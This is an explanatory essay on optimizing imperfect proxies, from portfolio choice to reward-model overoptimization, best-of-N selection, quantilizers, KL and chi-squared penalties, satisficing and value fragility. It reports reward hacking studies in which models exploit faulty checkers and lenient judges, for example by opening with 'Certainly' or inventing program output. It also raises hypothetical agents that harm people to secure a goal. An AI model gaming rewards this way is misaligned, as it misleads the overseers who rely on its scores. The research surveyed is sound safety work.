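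DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 methods of optimal portfolio choice with splitting the money equally among the assets. In seven data sets, no method was consistently better than the equal split on later returns, as measured by Sharpe ratio, risk-adjusted return or amount of trading. They calculated that, for values typical of US stocks, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

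Equal shares do well for much the same reason as equal weights did in Dawes's small samples. They require no estimates, so they can't magnify estimation errors. But they aren't necessarily the best portfolio. As *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* points out, the research is more mixed than the popular story that a simple rule beats optimization for the next 500 years.

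## What happens when learned objectives are optimized harder?

AI developers have a problem similar to the investor's, because they optimize an estimate of what people want, based on past judgements. To find out whether optimizing harder helps, researchers need a measure of true performance that isn't used in the optimization. They can then optimize the estimate harder and record both scores.

The estimate is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until

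1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

is close to the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. The score then serves as a proxy utility. Best-of-N selection chooses among a language model's answers and leaves the model itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the model, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The usual gauge of how hard they have optimized is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the optimized model and the starting one. It is the average, over answers from the optimized model, of

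ln (probability of the answer after optimization / probability before)

For best-of-N selection there is an exact formula. Let u be the share of all possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of N answers, u has the density N × u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL distance = ln N − (N − 1)/N

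This is 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, because human judgements of every answer would have been expensive. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

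The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

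The formulas also show how much gold score is lost by stopping before or after the peak. The table gives the gain in gold score as a share of the gain at the peak.

| d as a multiple of its best value | Best-of-N selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

The best-of-N column follows 1 − (1 − d/d*)², the same curve as in the earlier example of choosing an amount, so the amount of optimization also has a flat maximum. If the best N is 1,000, using 60,000 still gives 91% of the maximum gain. At much larger N the gain collapses, though the figures there are only as reliable as the formulas. The columns don't show which method is safer, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-N selection to get the same improvement.

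Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, since they only slow the rise in true utility. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which stronger optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as very long ones. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

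The design measures how well small networks imitate a large one, so it can't show whether the large one departs from what people want.

### Sudden drops in simulated worlds

In a simulator, researchers can write down the true utility exactly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) did this for traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and tested nine faulty proxies. The researchers made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. True utility fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly.

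In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Agents with small networks merged the car into the traffic. Those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its commute. Nothing in the results for smaller networks indicated that this would happen, because the larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour that scored better on the proxy.

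Four of the nine proxies had the right attributes but the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a fall in true utility. The other five replaced, added or omitted an attribute, or measured it in only part of the simulated world, and four of them led to a fall. This fits the idea that wrong weights are the milder error, but nine cases is a small sample, and Pan and colleagues chose how large each error was. One of the apparently harmless proxies gave too little weight to smooth movement in the Atari game. Under that proxy too, true utility rose and then fell when the agent was trained for longer instead of being given a larger network.

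### Best-of-N selection with newer reward models

Optimizing an imperfect proxy harder does not have to make true quality rise and then fall. The effect depends on which answers the proxy's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. All its scores are wrong, but the answer it scores highest is always the best one.

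*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways true performance can change as N grows in best-of-N selection: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that performance never changes direction more than once, but this needs an extra condition, that true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Suppose the answers in the bottom half by proxy score are wrong, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are right, those between the 99th and 99.99th are wrong, and the few above that are right. Best-of-7 selection then gives a right answer 92% of the time, best-of-500 only 6%, and best-of-100,000 almost always. So a decline in performance doesn't prove that a still stronger search would do worse.

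In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only among its top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when this affected just the top 5%, a gentler form of selection did about 10% better than best-of-N once N reached about 50. This is because the answer the proxy scores highest out of 50 has a 92% chance of being in the faulty region, compared with 5% for a random answer.

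They also tested trained proxies on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using another reward model as the gold standard, and again found cases where true performance rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a firmer standard, which was whether the chosen answer was correct. Its language model was Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, and N went up to 512.

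| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Share of the best lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 90% |

The curve for arithmetic is fairly flat at the top, while the one for varied reasoning collapses. These results come from an open reward model released in 2023, but two small, newer ones also led to a decline on GSM8K. The error seems to be that the reward model systematically overrates answers that look thorough. In one example, it ranked a long, neatly numbered solution near the top even though the solution halved the amount of laundry for the wrong person. That solution also ignored the required format, so part of the decline may come from answers that the automatic marking couldn't read properly.

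A flat top is what we should expect when the proxy only passes or fails an answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N answers and submits a random one of those that pass. Suppose a share p of answers are right, and the checker passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. Write s = tp + f(1 − p) for the share that pass. The chance of submitting a right answer is then

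(tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

If p is 20%, t is 90% and f is 5%, the success rate is 18% with one answer, 75% with ten and 82% with a hundred. Adding more answers never raises it above 82%, but never lowers it either, because a wrong answer that passes can't outscore a right one that also passes. The ceiling is much lower when right answers are rare. If only one answer in 1,000 is right, the same checker never gets the success rate above 2%, because nearly everything it passes is wrong.

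### Reasoning models and faulty checkers

Developers also train models for mathematics and programming with checkers, which are programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key or run its code against tests. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever passes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks, including those done by other language models.

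Random errors often cost little. If the checker wrongly passes a share f of wrong answers and wrongly fails a share m of right ones, a right answer earns on average

J = 1 − f − m

more than a wrong one. As long as J is positive, training moves in the right direction, only more slowly. For example, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. This is a flat maximum much like those in decision analysis, since a very large error in the objective cost only 4 points. But not every model is so tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

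Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where the right answer is always known, and built errors into the checker that graded the answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models switched to another format, so the error only delayed their learning. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy dropped to 0.6%.

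Starting with "Certainly" involves no trade-off with accuracy, because the model can still do the sum properly. Accuracy nevertheless stops improving, because every answer already earns the full reward. The "python" error looks similar but does involve a trade-off, because the model took up the habit of writing a short program and inventing its output instead of doing the real calculation.

A low initial error rate does not protect against collapse, because a rare error can become common once training rewards it. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. This supports Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, at least for errors of this kind.

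Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses without planted errors. When a small model was rewarded using another network's ratings of its reasoning steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment, the judge was a language model that tended to accept stock openings, and by the end 94% of the trained model's answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

However, models don't find every flaw. In one experiment, programming tests that passed some faulty code raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on fresh problems by only 0.2. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, models learned to exploit six of eight such biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other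 two.

Machine-checked proofs gave one of the best results. When there is no answer key, developers can reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, but accuracy can collapse. In one run, it fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. Chen and colleagues therefore required a proof of the most common answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. All three models they trained this way scored about as high on average across nine benchmarks as when trained on the true answers (35.4% and 35.6% in one comparison).

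Errors can still enter when the problem is translated into Lean. The computer checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the original problem. In that system, 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. The proxy was therefore still imperfect, but its remaining errors were apparently hard for the model to exploit.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

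### Rubrics, judges and agents

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have an answer key. Developers often write a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it is a weighted sum of the kind decision analysts use.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weaker judge and again with a stronger one. They tested its medical answers on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with a weaker judge and had a stronger one grade their answers every 20 steps. *Better Call Reward* (2026) covers a model for legal questions, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers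 an agent that searches for information before answering. Both used known correct answers as the standard.

| Training run | Best true performance | Later performance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | 31.2% (step 240) | 28% (step 600) | Fairly flat top |
| Yang and colleagues, science | 67.5% (about step 200) | 46% (step 600) | Steep fall |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, cheap judge | 0.293 (step 200) | A quarter of the gain lost (step 450) | Mild fall |
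| Mahmoud and colleagues, stronger judge | 0.316 (last check) | – | Still rising |
| *Better Call Reward* | 50% (step 15) | 33% (step 45) | Steep fall |
| *What Broke & Why* | 26.8% | 19.9% (step 1,000) | Loss of a quarter |

The main problem with the weaker judge was that the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. This judge often accepted answers that met only half of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three leading models check the judge's decisions that the model had newly met a medical criterion. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these decisions at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

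The legal model learned to sound like a lawyer, giving longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its correct answers fell from 42 to 28 in early results, but these covered only 84 questions. The final test, on 320 questions, gives stronger evidence that accuracy fell. The model's answers to 141 questions went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

The search agent's trouble came from the form of its reward, which added up separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format. In a sum, these points can make up for a wrong answer, as low rent made up for darkness in the windowless room. The developers first suspected the limit on answer length, but doubling it didn't help.

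When a model judges true performance, its errors might account for part of a measured decline. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge can't make true performance seem to fall while the proxy rises, but errors that change along with the answers could. Still, performance also fell in the arithmetic, legal and search experiments, where the right answers were known.

A rising curve needs the same caution. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare medical answers from the starting model and the model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

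These losses seem to come from attributes that the rubric neglected or nearly neglected. About 90% of its weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on their being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers therefore earned more, and the reward did little to stop them from becoming bloated or wrong. HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to what an answer includes, which may be why the model's HealthBench score was still rising.

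## Can a limit on optimization keep errors cheap?

One response to overoptimization is to stop short of the proxy's maximum. This seems to sacrifice little, because the last gains in proxy utility often cause the largest losses in true utility. In Neth's example, a machine that accepted 2% less happiness than the maximum could achieve about 10 more points of beauty.

McClelland's circular frontier allows a similar trade-off. A friend who forgets about light takes the flat that scores 1 on rent and 0 on light. Accepting 0.99 on rent would allow 0.14 on light, and accepting 0.95 would allow 0.31, because near any smooth peak a small loss in score allows a large move. On a straight frontier, giving up 0.01 on rent would add only 0.01 on light.

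However, a lower target only makes a brighter flat acceptable. A friend who will accept 0.99 on rent still has no reason to prefer a flat with some light to an equally cheap one without any, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the proxy.

### Letting a person choose

Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, argue that every model omits some objectives, so analysts should present several near-optimal solutions that differ as much as possible and let a person choose among them. Their example is the economist George Stigler's 1945 problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets nine nutritional requirements using 77 foods. The solution consists of flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried beans, and costs 10.86 cents a day in 1939 prices.

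To find alternatives, they used Hop, Skip and Jump, a method Brill and colleagues published in 1982. The analyst first sets a tolerance, such as a cost up to 10% above the minimum. Among the diets within that tolerance, the computer finds the one that spends least on the foods in the first solution. It then looks for one that spends least on the foods in either of the first two solutions, and so on.

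In the first alternative, 84% of the spending still went on the original foods when the tolerance was 2%. That share fell to half at a tolerance of 10% and to zero at 40%. The original diet and six alternatives at the 10% level contained 17 different foods between them. Any average of acceptable diets is also acceptable, so a cook could serve all 17 for at most 10% extra.

This works well when people recognize the neglected attribute as soon as they see it. A cook can tell that a diet is dull. A tenant who visits seven flats will notice the dark one, but not a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide.

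### Quantilizers

A person can't compare alternatives for every decision an AI system makes. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a paper in which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed leaving the choice partly to chance. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by proxy utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that a person might take.

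The guarantee follows from one fact. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy overlooks, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

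Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose again that one flat in 10,000 has a dangerous boiler and outscores every safe flat. A tenant who picks at random runs a risk of 0.01%. The dangerous flats are all in the top 1%, where they make up one flat in 100, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 runs a risk of 1%, which is exactly the limit. A friend who takes the top scorer from a very long list runs a risk close to 100%.

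Best-of-N selection has the same kind of limit, since it makes no option more than N times as likely. The best of 100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer's pick averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected proxy utility than the quantilizer.

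To see how small q should be, suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a person's own choices have an expected hidden harm of 0.1 points, perhaps from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 points. The table shows utility relative to the average proxy score.

| q | Expected proxy utility | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
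| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 0.025 | 23.4 | 4 | 19.4 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 0.001 | 33.7 | 100 | −66.3 |

The best q is about 0.025, and the maximum is fairly flat around it. A q that is much too large loses at most 19.5 points, but one that is much too small can lose far more, because the proxy gain rises slowly as q shrinks while the limit on harm rises in proportion to 1/q.

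### Where the guarantee wears thin

Multiplying a tiny risk by 100 matters a great deal if the harm is enormous. If one in a million human choices leads to a catastrophe, one in 10,000 choices by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent choices is 63%, compared with 1% for the person.

A quantilizer that chooses each step of a plan separately can do much worse. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and at each step a person would take the harmful action one time in 100, and so would carry out the whole plan one time in a million. If the proxy ranks the harmful action first at every step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will carry out the plan every time.

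Quantilizing over whole plans restores the limit of 100 but leaves little room to choose better actions, because in a ten-step plan the probability of each action can rise by a factor of only 1.58 on average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and shows that computing the best policy is not fundamentally harder than in ordinary optimization.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is safe only if most of the apples are good, and they ask where a trusted distribution would come from.

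Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition, a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so the person seems to do no harm. But if the top 1% of actions by proxy score are all harmful, a quantilizer that chooses from them loses 1,000 points every time. If proxies can underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

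Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of human play as the base. In one, the true goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forward for as long as possible, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximize the proxy leaned too far and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on a sample of the best recordings, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theorem.

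### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers of language models usually use a softer limit. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a common way to reduce the exploitation of reward models is to penalize the KL distance from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average proxy score − λ × KL distance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier model serves as a reference policy, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation.

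Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty based on a different measure, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of

(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy) − 1

KL distance averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly as behaviour becomes very unusual. If an action's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1, the KL distance is 9.2 and the χ² divergence is 9,999. If it rises from 1 in a million to 1, they are 13.8 and 999,999. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the χ² divergence, which is about 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

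This penalty comes from a theorem. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over everything the reference policy does. In units of standard deviations, the proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², as long as the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. Therefore

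true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options, χ² is at most 1/q − 1. If r is 0.9 and scores are normally distributed, picking from the top 10% raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and true reward by at least 0.5 standard deviations. For the top 1%, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −1.9 standard deviations, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

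The second change is for long tasks. The usual penalty compares what the two policies do in a given situation, and Laidlaw and colleagues also compare which situations the policies lead to. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the reference policy under the usual penalty, but it leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

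The table shows the true reward in four tasks, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The usual penalty is the KL penalty on individual actions.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Usual penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
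| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The χ² penalty also clearly improved glucose control, while the usual penalty did not. For the language model, the difference between the two was too small to show which was better, because results under the usual penalty varied by 0.27 between runs. In the pandemic task, even the χ² penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

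These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that developers can't choose the strength this way without knowing the true reward. They also found that the resulting policies sometimes reached situations the reference policy never did, where the correlation puts no limit on the harm. This happened partly because the network that estimates how far a policy has moved had too little training.

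Liu and colleagues instead trained policies to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that the correlation allows. These policies did better in the worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies and earned similar true reward. But developers must still choose r, and the best value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across five tasks.

Other researchers measure unfamiliarity differently. Yu and colleagues penalize answers unlike the model's typical ones in best-of-N selection. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts changes in the network to directions taken from training runs without reward hacking. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance.

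### Aiming for enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough. A satisficing friend might take the first flat that scores at least 50. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimization with less effort, because behaviour changes once the chooser reaches the target. In its simulations, exploration never settled down when the target was too high.

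If the friend sees flats in random order, taking the first acceptable one is the same as picking an acceptable flat at random. This makes the friend a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of acceptable flats. But if landlords with dangerous boilers advertise first, the friend may get a dangerous flat every time, and the limit of 1/q no longer holds.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops a version for several attributes and long sequences of actions. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, such as ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each. At each step, the agent chooses actions and narrower targets for the following steps so that the expected totals stay within the set. Several plans usually do this, so the agent can use safety rules to choose among them. A maximizer could use such rules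 only to choose among plans tied for best.

The algorithm guarantees success if the target is achievable and the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent that should buy ten apples could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. It also covers only the attributes on the list, so the safety rules have to protect anything else.

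### Updating the proxy

All these methods keep the same proxy and limit how the system pursues it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who regularly replaces the proxy. In their content recommendation example, revenue, quality, diversity and well-being start at 1, 3, 6 and 7. An attribute's sensitivity (true utility per unit of budget) is 1 divided by twice its level, so revenue and quality have the highest sensitivities at the start. A proxy based on those two is therefore a good choice at first, but the designers should have replaced it later.

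Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in it also improve true utility. The person can then update the proxy as the sensitivities change. This result depends on several conditions:

- The machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces a neglected attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. Without this condition, the machine could do great harm for a tiny gain, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.
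- The machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy.
- The person knows which attributes are most sensitive at each update.
- The machine doesn't stop the person from updating the proxy or switching it off.

The gains may end before true utility reaches its maximum. To guarantee the maximum, the machine must also hold every attribute outside the current proxy constant, and each proxy must include the most and the least sensitive attributes. In the example, the first proxy would be revenue plus well-being. With quality and diversity fixed, the machine does best by setting revenue and well-being to 5.24 each, which raises true utility from 17 to 19.5. The second proxy would be quality plus diversity, and the machine would set each of these to 4.74. True utility is then 19.97, just below the maximum of 20, compared with 14.1 under the original proxy.

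This works because no neglected attribute can fall far in one round before the person looks again. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. The person must also observe well-being, the hardest attribute to measure.

### The price of restraint

When the proxy's errors are harmless, a limit on optimization lowers true utility without preventing any harm. With normally distributed errors as large as the variation in true utility, the highest-scoring of a million flats had an average true utility of 3.44. A flat picked at random from the top-scoring 1% averaged 1.88, which is 45% less.

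*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimization as a safety measure because limiting an agent's planning across the board would greatly reduce its performance, probably by more than the gain in safety would justify. It also discusses a narrower limit, on how far into the future outcomes count in training. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) rewarded each step an agent took according to whether an overseer approved of it, and ignored later outcomes. This removed the incentive for strategies that exploit the reward over many steps.

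In the comments on *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig, who worked on the aspiration-based agents, replies to a similar objection that an agent can be powerful without maximizing. Heitzig correctly points out that the policy with the highest true utility will usually not be the one that maximizes an imperfect proxy, but we can't tell from this which of the other policies is better.

Competition could make limits hard to maintain. In the table for quantilizers, a firm that moves from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 gains 7 points of proxy utility. Customers can see that gain at once, but the added risk may stay hidden for years. A firm could also loosen the limit without changing q, by using each optimized system as the base for the next. After three rounds with q = 0.1, harmful behaviour could be 1,000 times as common as in the original base.

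It is also unclear whether a mild optimizer would remain mild. A commenter on Heitzig's post argues that the real danger is a competent agent whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it maximizes anything. An agent that wants only a billion paperclips might still eliminate people to make sure it gets them. Heitzig's answer is to set the required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to remove every threat to its plan. This removes one reason for extreme behaviour, but the agent might still choose a harmful plan that meets the target.

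MIRI raises the related problem that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. But if people already hand over one decision in 100 to a powerful maximizer, and those decisions get the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always hand over the decision.

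## Would slightly wrong values ruin a strongly optimized future?

Some writers on AI expect that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at almost everything, could one day decide what happens to the whole world. It could choose any future that the available matter and energy allow. If it pushed the things missing from its objective to extremes, people could not escape the result the way a tenant can leave a bad flat.

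Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. His main example is a mind with almost all human values but not boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not the real things, so it only simulates them. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

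Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind could repeat the same thing endlessly. A maximizer explores only as long as exploring is worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and a mind without this desire wouldn't acquire it by becoming more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their 2025 book. They use it to show that a system could share most of our values and still create a terrible future. They don't offer it as a forecast, because engineers who could give a system every human value but one could almost certainly also keep it from acting until they had finished.

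### Why one missing value could matter so much

The boredom argument has two steps. The first resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that a neglected attribute ends up at its minimum. Adding variety lowers quality, because every experience other than the best one scores lower, so a mind that doesn't value variety gives it all up.

The second step is that a future without variety is worth almost nothing, however good its one experience is. This doesn't follow from the theorem. In a weighted sum, losing all variety would lower utility by at most variety's weight times its range. For the loss to be total, true utility has to behave more like a product, as it did for the tenant who couldn't do without daylight. Yudkowsky thinks several human values, though not all, are indispensable in this way.

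Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), explores this kind of product. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, only 7% as much as one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48.

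A small extension of this model separates misweighing a value from omitting it. Suppose the five factors are happiness, freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety, and the level of each is its share of a fixed stock of resources. All five matter equally, so the best future gives each a fifth. A system that maximizes a product with weights as exponents,

x₁^v₁ × x₂^v₂ × ... × x₅^v₅

where the weights add up to 1, gives each factor a share of resources equal to its weight. The table shows what happens when the system gives variety too little weight and divides the rest equally among the other four. The middle column measures value by the product with the correct exponents of 0.2, and the last by the plain product, as in Forethought's model.

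| Weight on variety, compared with the correct weight | Value kept, exponents of 0.2 | Value kept, plain product |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 96% | 80% |
| A tenth | 74% | 23% |
| A hundredth | 48% | 2% |
| A millionth | 8% | 0.0002% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% |

Halving the weight does little harm, but omitting variety destroys all the value. The two columns rank the same futures in the same order but differ in how bad they make the intermediate errors. To choose between them, we need to know which risks are worth taking. Forethought counts a future as half as good as the best one if it is just as desirable as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

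An error in the form of the utility function can be as destructive as omitting a factor, even if the weights are almost perfect. Suppose the system's function includes all five factors but adds them instead of multiplying them, and gives happiness a weight of 0.21 and the others slightly less. The system then puts all its resources into happiness, which leaves the other four factors at zero and makes the product zero.

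### How much weight is enough?

A more hopeful argument starts from a system that maximizes a mixture of two reasonable values, such as satisfying people's preferences and giving them pleasure. Changing the weight on preferences from 5% to 95% would lead to a very different future, but either future might be acceptable because both values would still have some weight. The danger of losing one of them would be serious only near 0% or 100%.

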